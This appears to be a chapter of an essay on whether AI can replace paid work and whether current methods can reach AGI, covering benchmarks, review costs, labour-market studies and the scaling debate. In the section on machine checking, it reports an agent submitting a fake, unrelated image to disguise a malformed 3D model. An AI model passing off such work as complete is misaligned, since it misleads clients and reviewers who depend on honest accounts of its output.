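*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's test of how well models do paid office work. The test covers 44 mostly digital occupations, including law, nursing management and accounting, whose workers together earn $3 trillion a year in the United States. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. Each task includes a request, often with files to work from, and a finished product made by a professional.

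For 220 of the tasks, other people in the same occupation compared a model's work with the professional's without knowing which was which. Each comparison took them over an hour on average. In autumn 2025 the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, equalled or beat the professional in 47.6 per cent of comparisons. In December OpenAI reported 70.9 per cent for GPT-5.2. Much stronger models have come out since.

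Patwardhan and colleagues also used the formula above to calculate the cost of trying a model first. The results below are for the average task with GPT-5, which won 39 per cent of the time.

| | Cost per task |
|---|---|
| Attempt by GPT-5 | $0.76 |
| Review by a professional | $86 |
| Professional redoes the failures | $220 |
| **Total with GPT-5 first** | **$307** |
| **Professional alone** | **$361** |

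GPT-5's attempt cost 474 times less than the professional's work, but the company would save only 15 per cent by trying GPT-5 first. Nearly all the cost of trying it came from reviewing its output, which took 109 minutes on average. An older model, GPT-4o, was even cheaper per attempt, but it beat the professional's work so rarely that trying it first would have raised the total cost by about 11 per cent.

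These figures use a strict standard, because they count the model's work as a failure whenever the judge preferred the professional's. On the good-enough view, the work only has to be adequate. When other experts reviewed the tasks GPT-5 had lost, they rated about 29 per cent of its attempts bad or catastrophic, and most of the rest acceptable but not as good as the professional's. A company that accepted anything adequate could have used roughly 80 per cent of GPT-5's work, and by the same formula its average cost would have fallen to about $150.

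This strongly supports the good-enough view, with one large reservation. About 3 per cent of GPT-5's failures, or nearly 2 per cent of everything it produced, were catastrophic, a category that includes insulting a customer and giving a wrong diagnosis. If reviewers missed all of these and each cost $11,500, the whole saving would disappear. Patwardhan and colleagues say their analysis leaves out the cost of such mistakes. It also leaves out the cost of reviewing the professional's work and the chance that that work is bad, and including those would favour the model.

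GDPval's tasks are easier than the same work in an office, because each request contains everything the worker needs to know. When the researchers cut the requests to 42 per cent of their length, GPT-5 did worse and struggled to work out the missing context. The test also leaves out tasks that depend on talking to colleagues or on knowledge that nobody has written down.

### Whole projects

Freelance work provides a harder test. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 240 projects for *Remote Labor Index*, most from freelancers on the job platform Upwork, who supplied the client's brief, the input files and the work they delivered. The projects include architectural plans, animated advertisements, jewellery designs, games and data analysis. On average, they took the freelancers 28.9 hours and cost $633, though half cost $200 or less.

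An agent gets the brief and the files and has to deliver the whole project. Three people then compare its work with the freelancer's and vote on whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least equally good. The share of projects that pass is the automation rate. When the benchmark launched in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, scored 2.5 per cent. Evaluators described 46 per cent of the agents' deliverables as poor in quality and 36 per cent as incomplete, such as an eight-second video for a client who wanted eight minutes.

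Scores have since risen quickly. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 15.8 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in July 2026. Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026) puts Claude Fable 5.2 at 41.3 per cent in the rankings of 10 November, Claude Opus 5.5 at 21.3 and GPT-6 Astra at 20.8. The Center, which runs the test with the data company Scale AI, said on X that the score was doubling every three months, though the Dutch site points out that a percentage can't keep doubling for long.

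Part of the rise comes from better conditions for the agents. By July they had up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional programs, and a second agent that criticised each draft until it accepted one or the budget ran out. These changes make the scores harder to compare over time, but an employer could set up an agent the same way.

### Why the two tests disagree

In autumn 2025 GPT-5 matched or beat professionals on 39 per cent of GDPval's tasks but completed only 1.7 per cent of the freelance projects. Much of the difference comes from the kind of work. GDPval consists largely of documents, spreadsheets and slides, whereas many of the projects require 3D models, video or sound, and agents at the time could barely check their own work in those formats.

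A project also has more parts that can go wrong. If a project had four independent parts and the client rejected it when any part was bad, an agent that did each part well 39 per cent of the time would complete 2.3 per cent of projects (0.39⁴), and one that did each part well 80 per cent of the time would complete 41 per cent. Real projects aren't this regular, but the example shows that a moderate improvement at single tasks can produce a sudden rise in finished projects.

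How long a project takes a person doesn't seem to have much effect on whether an agent can complete it. METR's time horizons are based on the assumption that longer tasks are harder for agents, but the Center for AI Safety found that agents' success rate didn't fall on the longer freelance projects. In July, agents could finish in minutes some digital art and programming that would take a person hours, but they failed to transcribe music or test a game by playing it, which a skilled person does quickly.

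Neither test shows how much of a whole job an agent could do. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, expect progress on both to go along with real usefulness, but say the tasks are too self-contained for a high score to mean that a profession can be fully automated. The freelance test excludes teamwork, physical work and anything that requires talking to the client, so a system that completed all 240 projects might still be unable to find out what a client wanted.

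Results also depend on how strictly a test defines "good enough". On Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, a test of long professional workflows, the top model, Gemini 4 Carbon, scored 77.4 per cent but passed only 45.9 per cent of tasks. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* gives agents 50 professional tax assignments and requires them to meet 95 per cent of the marking criteria. The best model passed 10.8 per cent of the time. Surge AI sells training data, so it benefits when companies believe their models need more of it. But a strict threshold makes sense for tax returns, because a client can't use one that is only three-quarters right.

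### Letting a machine do the checking

If checking is the main expense, a company will be tempted to have a model do that too. The Center for AI Safety tried this with the freelance projects, building an AI judge that opened both versions of each project in the appropriate software and decided whether a client would accept the agent's work. The Center first adjusted the judge until its success rates for four earlier models matched those from human evaluators, then tried it on two newer models.

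| | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Projects accepted by people | 6.25% | 8.33% |
| Projects accepted by the AI judge | 17.9% | 18.8% |

The judge must have passed at least 12 per cent of GPT-5.5's failures and 11 per cent of Opus 4.8's, slightly more than the one in ten missed by the checker in the example. Because most attempts failed, a client who relied on the judge would have received bad work from GPT-5.5 nearly two times in three. The judge ranked the models in roughly the right order, so it is still useful for comparing them.

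One of GPT-5.5's projects shows how such errors get through. The client wanted a floor plan, a 3D model of a redesigned bathroom, and realistic pictures of the model. GPT-5.5 made a malformed 3D model and used an image generator to produce an attractive but unrelated picture. Anyone who looked only at the picture would have accepted the work. The checker had to open the 3D model and inspect its geometry to notice that the picture was fake.

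Even very reliable systems leave some errors for people to find. The analyst firm Signal65 tested a model that completed 98.6 per cent of single office jobs, and calculated that a company running 10,000 jobs a month would have about 140 failures to catch. The model failed about one in ten of the hardest five-step workflows. A person who checks 10,000 jobs to find 140 failures will probably pay less attention, so a more reliable model can make each remaining failure harder to catch.

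Work is easy to check in some fields. Programmers can run tests, mathematicians can check proofs with Lean, and anyone who orders a logo can see at once whether they like it. The good-enough view is most plausible for work like this, and least plausible where a checker would have to repeat most of the work, as when an auditor looks for something missing from a set of accounts.

### The price of a finished task

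Supporters of the good-enough view often point out that the price of a token keeps falling. The price of reaching a given level of performance is also falling, sometimes faster. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that this second price fell by a factor of almost 32 a year at high levels of performance, but only about 1.7 a year at the lowest. At the faster rate, a task that cost $320 would cost about $10 a year later.

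But companies often want the newest model, and newer models often use more tokens per task. *The Price of Progress* finds that on some tests a significant part of the apparent progress came from using more expensive models. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that compares models, reported that GPT-6 Astra cost $7.09 per programming task at maximum effort. That is trivial next to a programmer's wage, but costs rise quickly on unfamiliar problems. On ARC-AGI-3, Astra cost far more per game than the human testers did.

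The budgets for the freelance projects have also grown. According to Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, an agent could originally spend up to $30 on each project. By July the limit was $50 for most models and $150 for Fable 5, which costs more per token. The table compares the most an agent could spend with pH, the human labour the agent would save on an average project. Fable 5.2 is assumed to have had the same budget as Fable 5.

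| Agent | Automation rate | Most it could spend | Human labour saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manus, October 2025 | 2.5% | $30 | $16 |
| Claude Fable 5, July 2026 | 15.8% | $150 | $100 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026 | 41.3% | $150 | $261 |

On this estimate, trying the agent first would have lost money until some time in the second half of 2026. With Fable 5.2, it would save $111 on an average project, less the cost of checking. But on a $200 project, the agent would save only $83 of labour, so trying it first would save money only if the agent spent much less than its limit, as agents often do. The table may also overstate the savings, because agents tend to succeed on cheaper projects. The six projects that Manus completed were worth $287 on average, less than half the average for the whole set.

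Prices are falling for work that models can already do well, but work they have only recently become able to do is often expensive. A company that can wait a year will usually pay much less for the same result.

### Output and profits

If the third premise held widely, companies that used AI would produce more or spend less. The economists Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang looked for this effect in software, and MIT Sloan reported their results in September 2026. AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, and downloads did not rise to match.

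Writing code is only one part of making software. If a team writes code 2.8 times as fast and everything else takes as long as before, its total output rises by a factor of

1 / (1 − c + c/2.8)

where c is the share of the work that consists of writing code. When c is 36 per cent, this comes to 1.3, the same as the observed rise in releases. More coding activity isn't the same as faster coding, so this can't be an estimate of c. But it shows that a large gain on one task is compatible with a small gain overall, even if the AI's code is good. The downloads suggest another limit, since people don't need twice as many apps because programmers can write them.

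The consulting firm McKinsey found a similar gap in its August 2026 survey, *The state of AI in 2026*. Among firms with revenue above $1 billion, 40 per cent were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. Yet only 37 per cent of firms reported any effect on operating profit, little changed from the year before. The survey relies on what managers report, and firms could be passing the savings on to customers because of competition. Firms may also need years to reorganise around a new technology, as they did with electric motors, so the 2026 figures are only weak evidence about its eventual effects.

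### Who loses work first

Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford University study payroll records from ADP, which handles the pay of millions of American workers. In August 2025 they reported that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 per cent relative to less exposed ones. Older workers in the same occupations had seen no similar fall. In an update a year later, they put the gap for young workers at 19 per cent but found no widespread displacement.

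They compared groups of workers and didn't observe a machine taking over anyone's job. They allowed for shocks that hit a whole firm at once, which rules out some other explanations. But employers may also have cut junior hiring in these occupations after overhiring during the pandemic.

A fall in demand appears sooner on freelance platforms than in payrolls, because a client who no longer needs a freelancer can stop posting jobs. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) describes a study by Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of the University of California, Los Angeles, who followed 49,610 Upwork freelancers through more than two million contracts from 2021 to March 2026. In the job categories most exposed to LLMs, demand fell by about 7 per cent after ChatGPT appeared. A freelancer's education, job history and ratings became about 7.8 per cent less useful for predicting who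 got hired, while the hourly rate became more useful. Clients seem to have started treating these freelancers as more interchangeable and choosing by price, as the good-enough view would predict.

The smallest jobs have been affected most. Huxiu's *AI冲击自由职业小额合同* (2026) reports that Upwork's managers told investors that AI was hurting contracts worth $500 or less, and that entry-level postings fell by 29.3 per cent in the first half of 2026. Postings across the whole market fell by 19.1 per cent, so the loss of beginners' work can't account for the whole decline, and AI may not explain all of it.

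Cheap jobs seem to have gone to AI first because a model usually succeeds at them and clients can check a poster or a product description themselves in a minute. Based on cost alone, these jobs should have gone last, because replacing them saves little. Among Americans who needed digital or creative work, 57.5 per cent used AI to do it themselves and 19.1 per cent paid or hired someone, according to PYMNTS's *Digital Freelancers Find More Work and New Pressure on Pay* (2026). Some of the 57.5 per cent would never have hired anyone, so the figure doesn't measure lost jobs.

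The same survey found freelancers doing the checking and repair whose cost the formula includes. In PYMNTS's *The Wage to Wallet™ Index*, 36.6 per cent of digital freelancers said clients had asked them to fix or finish work produced by AI, and 28.7 per cent had been asked to lower their rates because AI could do the work more cheaply. But 45 per cent had more work than a year earlier, and only 15 per cent had less. These percentages are rough because the sample had only 144 digital freelancers, and it didn't include people who had already given up freelancing.

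OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, finds that projects involving AI have larger budgets and more hours of work. Both companies have an interest in that conclusion. Huxiu, however, reports that contracts for generative AI and creative production rose 90 per cent in a year while average revenue per contract fell 13 per cent. AI is clearly replacing people in small, self-contained jobs, but there is much less evidence that it is replacing whole occupations.

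### Jobs as bundles of tasks

A job contains many tasks. A legal assistant may draft letters, file documents, calm an angry client and notice conflicting dates in a contract. A machine that does nine of her ten tasks can't replace her if the tenth is essential. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer called this the O-ring theory, after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. When one bad part can ruin a product, improving the other parts makes the weakest one more important.

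The objection is correct about a single job, but an employer can rearrange jobs. Suppose ten assistants each spend 80 per cent of their time on tasks that a machine can do. The remaining work adds up to two full-time jobs, so the firm could keep two assistants and dismiss eight without automating anybody's whole job. This works if the leftover tasks are easy to combine, but not if each assistant must know her own clients or if too many clients need to speak to a person at the same time.

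The number of jobs also depends on demand. If two assistants can serve as many clients as ten did, the firm may cut its prices and attract more clients. To keep all ten assistants, it would need five times as much business. That is conceivable for a service that few people can now afford, but unlikely for one that most people already buy as often as they need.

### Replacement that adds little

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo distinguish two effects of automation on workers. The displacement effect takes tasks away from them. The productivity effect makes goods cheaper, so people have more money to spend and employers need more labour elsewhere. Acemoglu and Restrepo call technologies "so-so" when they are just good enough to replace workers but not much better than them, and give automated customer service as an example.

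If a machine does a task for $380 that a worker did for $400, the employer saves $20 and the worker loses $400 in pay. If the machine did it for $40, the worker would lose the same amount, but the employer would save $360. The employer, its customers or its other workers could spend that money, which would create much more demand for labour elsewhere than the $20 would. The overall gain may be smaller than the employer's saving, though. When a company replaces its telephone staff with a chatbot, customers do some of the checking and spend their own time finding out that an answer was wrong.

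This objection is to the further claim that a merely adequate system would bring about most of what people hope for from AGI. It doesn't affect premise 3, since a so-so machine does replace the worker. A machine that costs only slightly less than a worker could cause much of the unemployment people fear and produce little of the wealth. The usual reply is that prices will keep falling, so today's so-so machine will be much cheaper than a worker in a few years. The price of each attempt probably will keep falling, but GPT-5's attempts on GDPval already cost less than a dollar, so most further savings would have to come from fewer failures and cheaper checks.

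### The worker who learns

A person gets better at a job, while a static system has to receive the same instructions every time. Let b be the cost of briefing the model on each job. The condition becomes

a + b + v < pH

and H now falls as the worker gains experience. With a briefing cost of 40 and the other numbers from the first example, trying the model costs 110. A new employee who needs 400 worth of time per report is worth replacing, since the model-first average is 310. After two years, she might need only half as long. She then costs 200 per report, while the average with the model is 110 + 0.5 × 200 = 210, even though she would be the one to redo its failures. So the model is cheaper than the novice and slightly dearer than the veteran.

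That fits the Stanford finding that the youngest workers have fared worst, although it doesn't prove that this is the cause. It also suggests that if every firm saves money by not hiring novices, nobody will gain the experience to become a veteran, and no single employer has a reason to solve that problem.

There are good replies to this objection. When the lessons can be written down, a file of notes can reduce b to almost nothing, and the firm can give one agent's notes to a thousand others. A veteran usually earns more than a novice, so the employer keeps only part of the benefit of her speed. She may also leave and take what she has learned with her. Each new model may also have a higher p, in effect giving the firm a better worker that it didn't have to train. The objection is strongest for jobs that depend on long acquaintance with particular people, because notes help least there and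 a new model will come with no more information about those people than the last one.

### Whether replacing labour would amount to AGI

Premise 3 is less demanding than OpenAI's economic definition of AGI. A system can eliminate many jobs even if people still brief it, check its work and redo a fifth of it. It doesn't need to be highly autonomous or outperform anyone.

A collection of narrow machines could also replace a great deal of labour. The electronic calculator ended the job of the human computer, who did sums for a living, without being generally intelligent. Mazeika and colleagues point out that those workers could retrain for jobs the calculator couldn't do, because people have general abilities. They argue that a system able to do all current remote work, without having been fitted to those particular tasks, would probably have enough general ability to take on new jobs as they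 appeared.

Their condition about fitting is essential. Suppose machines eventually do every job on a list drawn up in 2026, and people have moved to jobs nobody had thought of when the list was made. If the same machines can take over the new jobs after a short briefing, it would be hard to deny that they are general. If a developer has to spend a year collecting data and training a new model for each job, the company still replaces labour, but its engineers do much of the learning. An employer might not care about the difference, but Chollet would, because his measure of intelligence counts all that data and training against the machine.

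A system could also be an AGI without replacing any workers. If it could do anything a person can, but a report cost $1,000 from the system and $400 from a person, employers would keep the person until the system's price fell.

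## What it means to say that current methods have no path

The conclusion of the no-path argument is that a static model trained by imitation cannot become AGI. People who repeat this conclusion can mean any of four things, some of which are much easier to defend than others.

| Name | The claim | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Present claim | Today's models are not AGI | A model already in use that meets the chosen definition |
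| Scaling claim | Larger models trained in the same way won't be AGI | A larger model that meets it, with no new method of training |
| System claim | No system built around such models will be AGI | An LLM with added memory, tools or further training that meets it |
| Successor claim | Such models won't help to produce a different system that is AGI | An AGI of another kind whose builders relied on LLMs |

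The system claim implies the scaling claim, because the simplest system a developer can build around a model is the model on its own. The successor claim is separate. Current models could help people build artificial general intelligence even if they can't reach it themselves, just as engineers used lathes, which can't fly, to make aeroplane engines.

People often cite evidence for one of these claims as if it supported another. The 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) asked only about scaling, but Gizmodo's *AI Experts Say We're on the Wrong Path to Achieving Human-Like AI* reported the answers as a judgment that the field was pursuing AGI the wrong way. A researcher who doubts that a bigger model will be enough could still expect the same model to succeed with a better memory.

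Sutton makes a similar jump. He told Sequoia Capital that nobody could get PhD-level expertise out of something that has stopped learning. Most products now on sale have fixed weights, so his argument is relevant to the present claim. But the system claim also needs a reason why developers couldn't change the weights. Optimists can make the opposite mistake. GPT-6 Astra did far better on ARC-AGI-3 in one harness than in another. That counts against the system claim but isn't evidence about scaling, because the model was the same size in both.

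The system claim also needs a rule for when a modified LLM stops being an LLM. Oak Lab's algorithms need a model trained from the start, but that model could still be a neural network that learned from the same text as an LLM. Suppose it kept learning from its users without forgetting. Sutton could say that a new kind of learning had succeeded where LLMs failed, while an engineer at OpenAI could call the model a new version of an LLM, even if they agreed on every fact about it.

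One reasonable rule is to count a system as built around an LLM if most of its knowledge comes from predicting text and a developer could make it by adding to an existing model. An agent that keeps notes would count, as would one with nightly LoRA updates or Google's sleep phases. Oak Lab's model would not count, nor would a system that learned mainly from video. Other rules are possible, but defenders of the system claim have to choose one beforehand. Otherwise they can describe any success as something other than an LLM.

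### Attempts at a proof

*Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) claims to prove mathematically that machines can't learn to think like people. Such a proof would be stronger evidence than any number of test results. The paper argues that the task is computationally intractable, meaning that the resources it requires grow impossibly fast as situations become more complex.

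They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions.

- She can collect examples of situations and what people do in them, without errors or bias.
- She can use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet.
- At least one program that fits in her computer's memory behaves as required.
- Her own program only has to choose human-like behaviour slightly more often than chance, and her method only has to produce such a program some of the time.

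For a situation s, let B_s be the behaviours that a person might show, B all possible behaviours, and A(s) the one that her program chooses. The program passes if

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

where n is the number of bits needed to describe a situation and ε(n) is a small margin. If 10 out of 1,000 possible behaviours are human-like, for example, choosing at random succeeds 1 per cent of the time, and the program has to beat that by the margin.

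They prove that, under a standard assumption in computer science, no method can do this in a number of steps limited by a fixed power of n. The difference between a fixed power and exponential growth matters in practice because when n is 100, n³ is a million, but 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰.

The proof borrows an artificial puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. A solver sees strings of bits, each with a yes or no answer, and knows that one of two things is true. Either some short, fast program always gives the right answer, or no short program does noticeably better than guessing. The solver has to say which. In 2022 Shuichi Hirahara proved that this is intractable. But a fast method for Dr Ingenia's task would solve it:

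1. Give the puzzle's examples to the learning method, which produces a program.
2. Test the program on fresh examples. Repeat both steps several times and keep the best program.
3. If that program does noticeably better than chance, answer that a perfect program exists. If it doesn't, answer that none does.

Since nobody can solve the puzzle quickly, the fast learning method can't exist. Van Rooij and colleagues infer from this that any AI system built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy", and that its resemblance to a human mind will disappear under rigorous testing.

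Guerzhoy (2024) points out in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* that the flaw is in step 1. The puzzle's examples don't have to have anything to do with people, so the proof rules out a method that could learn from almost any source of examples. Dr Ingenia only has to learn from human behaviour, which is highly structured. For example, people follow the rules when they play chess and mostly follow the grammar when they write English. A cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input beyond recovery, produces unlearnable examples, but nobody has shown that people behave like one.

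Guerzhoy shows the problem by replacing "human behaviour" in the proof with "labels for the photographs in ImageNet". The mathematics is unchanged, so labelling those photographs should be intractable too, yet neural networks learned to do it in 2012. By the same reasoning, even telling bright pictures from dark ones would be intractable. The mistake is like concluding that nobody can solve a newspaper sudoku because sudoku puzzles of unlimited size are hard in general.

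A defender could try to repair the proof by arguing that people with pen and paper can carry out any procedure, including the unlearnable ones. Guerzhoy replies that the data might then include their written working, which would make learning easier. If the data left out the working, the task would be unnatural, like predicting coded messages without the key. He adds that a learning method works well when its built-in biases suit the subject, as those of convolutional networks suit pictures. Nobody knows whether any biases suit human behaviour as a whole, and he doesn't claim to have proved that some do.

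Another difficulty is that the theorem sets its pass mark just above chance. A random string of letters is almost never a sensible reply to a question, so an LLM that usually replies sensibly does far better than chance. Van Rooij and colleagues answer that AI systems succeed in simple situations and behave unlike people under harder tests, but a system can differ from people in many ways and still pass. AGI also doesn't have to resemble a person. OpenAI's charter requires a system to outperform people, and a chess program does that partly by making moves that no person would consider.

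A more recent argument for impossibility starts from physics. In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) argue that human intelligence comes from a complex system that no mathematical model can capture adequately, so no computer can reproduce it. Their main reason is that such systems are non-ergodic, meaning that the average over one long history need not equal the average over many parallel histories. Their example is a gamble that multiplies a player's money by 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability, in every round.

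average over many players: (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05 per round

typical result for one player: √(1.5 × 0.6) ≈ 0.95 per round

After 100 rounds, the average is about 131 times the original stake, but a typical player has only 0.5 per cent of the stake left. Landgrebe and Smith argue that, similarly, a model's low error on past data does not guarantee that it will perform well once the world has changed.

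Landgrebe and Smith are right that learning from the past doesn't guarantee success in a different future, but people also learn from one past and usually manage. They accept that the mind is entirely physical, and say only that nobody could obtain the equations and starting conditions for a brain of roughly 10²⁶ particles. Developers don't need those equations or conditions, because training finds weights that work without a prior model of the brain. Landgrebe and Smith also object that even an exact simulation of one brain wouldn't predict an open-ended environment. The person whose brain it is doesn't predict it either, and a machine that coped as well as that person would be a strong candidate for AGI.

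### The dispute over scaling

The scaling claim depends on evidence, and the best-known evidence is a formula that both sides use. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that a language model's prediction error falls as a small power of C, the computing used to train it:

error ∝ C^(−0.05)

Ten times as much computing therefore reduces the error by about 11 per cent. Halving the error takes about a million (2²⁰) times as much. Optimists point out that the improvement has been predictable, while sceptics point to the amount of computing it requires. The formula can't settle this disagreement, because it doesn't specify what a model will be able to do at a given error.

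Marcus made this point in a March 2022 essay, *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, arguing that such regularities aren't laws of nature and that predicting words better isn't the same as understanding them. Three years later, most respondents to the AAAI (2025) survey seemed to agree with him. According to The Decoder, two-thirds of respondents worked in academia, and the report lists weaknesses in long-term planning, continual learning, memory for events and causal reasoning.

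The survey is now mostly of historical interest, because it predates GPT-5 and later models, and progress didn't stall. On an index that the research group Epoch AI builds from many tests, the best model scored 142 in December 2024, 150 in August 2025 and 167 in September 2026. Transformer says there is little hard evidence that scaling will stop working soon, only a hunch that such a crude strategy couldn't be enough.

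But this doesn't prove the survey's respondents wrong. Since 2024 developers have added long training with rewards, extended reasoning and much better harnesses, as well as more computing power. Someone who said in 2025 that scale alone wouldn't be enough can reply that the laboratories apparently agreed. The strict claim that scale alone is enough has become hard to test, because no leading company now relies only on scale.

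Tests designed by sceptics are more useful, because optimists can't have chosen them for being easy. Chollet published the first ARC-AGI puzzles in 2019 to measure the kind of reasoning he thought deep learning lacked, and LLMs did badly on them for years. ARC Prize has since verified a score of 98 per cent on them for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, at 52 cents a puzzle. About six months after the release of a later version, ARC-AGI-3, a model came close to a perfect score in one of the two main harnesses. The results show that Chollet underestimated what developers could get out of this kind of model, though he never said that solving the puzzles would amount to AGI.

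Marcus proposed a broader test in 2022, when he offered Elon Musk a $100,000 bet that AI would fail most of five tasks by 2029. Musk didn't accept, but the tasks are still a fair test.

| Marcus's task | State of the evidence in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Follow a film and explain what is going on | Probably close, though "accurately" depends on the judge |
| Answer questions about a novel reliably | Probably close, since a whole novel fits in the context window |
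| Cook competently in an unfamiliar kitchen | No public demonstration |
| Write 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description | Agents write programs this long, but not reliably without bugs |
| Turn any published proof into a form that a computer can check | Close, to judge by the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but "any" is a high bar |

He could still win, but the gap is much narrower than it was in 2022, except in the kitchen.

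Landgrebe and Smith object that benchmark scores are poor evidence of ability. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified, a popular programming test, after auditing 138 problems that a strong model had not consistently solved. It found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of them, and that some models could reproduce reference solutions they must have seen in training. Leading models at first scored about 23 per cent on SWE-bench Pro, a later test built partly from private code, while comparable models had scored more than 70 per cent on SWE-bench Verified. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that the new tasks were also longer and harder.

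Memorised answers raise a benchmark score, but many of the flawed problems rejected correct solutions, which lowers it. So the audit is a good reason to distrust that benchmark but only weak evidence that models can't program. It also can't explain away results on problems that had no answer to memorise, just as no training text contained a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

Belova, Kansal and colleagues at Princeton (2026) make a narrower objection in *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI*. They say that LLMs reason deeply only in subjects like mathematics and programming, which already have rigorous abstractions to build on. This would fit LLMs' strong results in mathematics and weaker ones on messy freelance projects, although mathematics being easier to check could also explain the difference. The researchers propose writing down the concepts of a field such as medicine or law explicitly,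 then using them to generate training material for a small specialised model. For a question about a new drug, a general model would pass parts of the work to a legal specialist and a biochemical one, then combine their answers. Belova and colleagues' argument against scaling up a single model is therefore far from a claim that current methods have no path to AGI. They expect a society of language models to approach its breadth.

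### The Bitter Lesson

Both sides in the scaling dispute appeal to "The Bitter Lesson", an essay that Sutton published in 2019. He wrote that for decades researchers had built knowledge of chess, speech or vision into programs, and that simpler programs that used more computing to search and learn had then outperformed them. Supporters of scaling think LLMs are the lesson's greatest success. Linguists spent years writing rules of grammar into programs, and a network that predicted text at enormous scale surpassed those programs.

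Sutton told Sequoia Capital that LLMs made it possible to use far more computing than before, but that they depend on human writing, which is in finite supply. He expects them to be overtaken, as earlier systems that relied on human knowledge were. The history of Go supports him to some extent. AlphaGo began by imitating human games, and its successor AlphaGo Zero, which learned only by playing against itself, beat it by 100 games to none.

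Sutton calls it "a big mistake" to make up the shortage of data with artificial data, because of the big world hypothesis. But a computer generated every game that AlphaGo Zero learned from. That worked because people knew the rules of Go exactly, as they do in mathematics and partly do in programming. Training with rewards in those subjects looks like an application of the Bitter Lesson. Sutton's objection is much stronger for teaching or nursing, where no program can check whether an answer was good.

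"The Bitter Lesson" generalises from a handful of fields, and it favours methods that improve with more computing over those that depend on human input. Developers now combine both kinds of method in a single model. The essay provides no way to tell which kind will limit the combined model, so it doesn't settle whether current methods can reach artificial general intelligence.

### Rival research programmes

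Some researchers who accept the system claim have started companies to build something else. The world models at Yann LeCun's AMI Labs build on the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture, or JEPA, which LeCun developed at Meta. A generative video model has to predict every pixel of the next picture, including each leaf on a tree beside the road. A JEPA system first compresses the picture into a summary, then predicts the next summary. With x as the present scene, a as an action and y as what follows, training reduces

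‖P(E(x), a) − E(y)‖²

where E is the network that makes the summaries and P is the network that predicts them. The summary can leave out the leaves and keep the car that is pulling out. One danger is that E learns to give the same summary for every scene, which brings the error to zero and teaches the system nothing, so the training needs an extra rule to keep the summaries varied.

Meta's V-JEPA 2, released in 2025, learned from more than a million hours of video and then about 62 hours of robot recordings. A robot using it could pick up and move objects it had never seen in roughly 65 to 80 per cent of attempts. That is impressive for so little robot data, but Transformer notes that planning with such models still works only for fairly short, specific tasks. LeCun hopes to extend it to goals such as launching a product in a new market, but nobody has shown that this can be done.

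Sutton and Javed's Oak Lab follows the Alberta Plan, a 12-step research programme from 2022. One of the first steps is to build a network that can keep learning, and the later ones concern abstractions. Javed gives the example of elite athletes, who often invent private words for very specific things they do. He wants an agent to discover such concepts from its own experience and then plan with them. The target is a system with a trillion weights that runs on 20 watts, about as much as a human brain uses. Javed admits that this is impossible with current memory chips. Sutton replies that if hardware efficiency doubles every 18 months, it will improve a hundredfold in ten years, so a 2,000-watt version, which they haven't yet built, would be enough today.

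Sutskever has said the least about his plans. He told Patel in 2025 that models generalise far worse than people do, and that he had ideas about why but couldn't discuss them freely. He called 2020 to 2025 the age of scaling, and said it was now "back to the age of research again, just with big computers". His company, Safe Superintelligence, has not published a method that outsiders could test.

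All of these programmes use neural networks, so even if one succeeded completely, that wouldn't show that deep learning has no path to AGI. None has yet produced a system that does general work as well as the leading LLMs. Javed's explanation, which he gave to Sequoia Capital, is that a new approach will get worse results before it gets better ones, and that the big laboratories can't accept this because they have products to sell. He may be right, but a programme that was going to fail would also get worse results in its early years.

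### How long a new paradigm might take

Even if AGI needs a method nobody has invented yet, it might still be close, as Scott Alexander argued in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, May 2026). The transformer had appeared nine years earlier, in 2017. A rule of thumb called Lindy's law gives a best guess of nine more years until another advance of that size, with a 25 per cent chance that it arrives within three.

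To derive these figures, suppose that the present is a random moment in the interval between two advances. The fraction of the interval that has passed, u, is then equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If t years have passed, the whole interval is t/u years long, and a wait of at most w more years means that u is at least t/(t + w). The chance of this is

P(wait ≤ w) = w / (w + t)

With t = 9, the chance is 25 per cent (3/12) for three years and 50 per cent (9/18) for nine years. The same formula gives a 25 per cent chance that the wait will exceed 27 years.

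The answer depends heavily on how large an advance AGI requires. Alexander applies the rule to the transformer and to modern deep learning, which he dates to 2010, but other dates in his timeline give very different results.

| Most recent advance of the required size | 25% chance within | 50% chance within |
|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought reasoning, 2024 | 8 months | 2 years |
| Transformer, 2017 | 3 years | 9 years |
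| Modern deep learning, 2010 | 5 years | 16 years |
| Multi-layer perceptron, 1967 | 20 years | 59 years |

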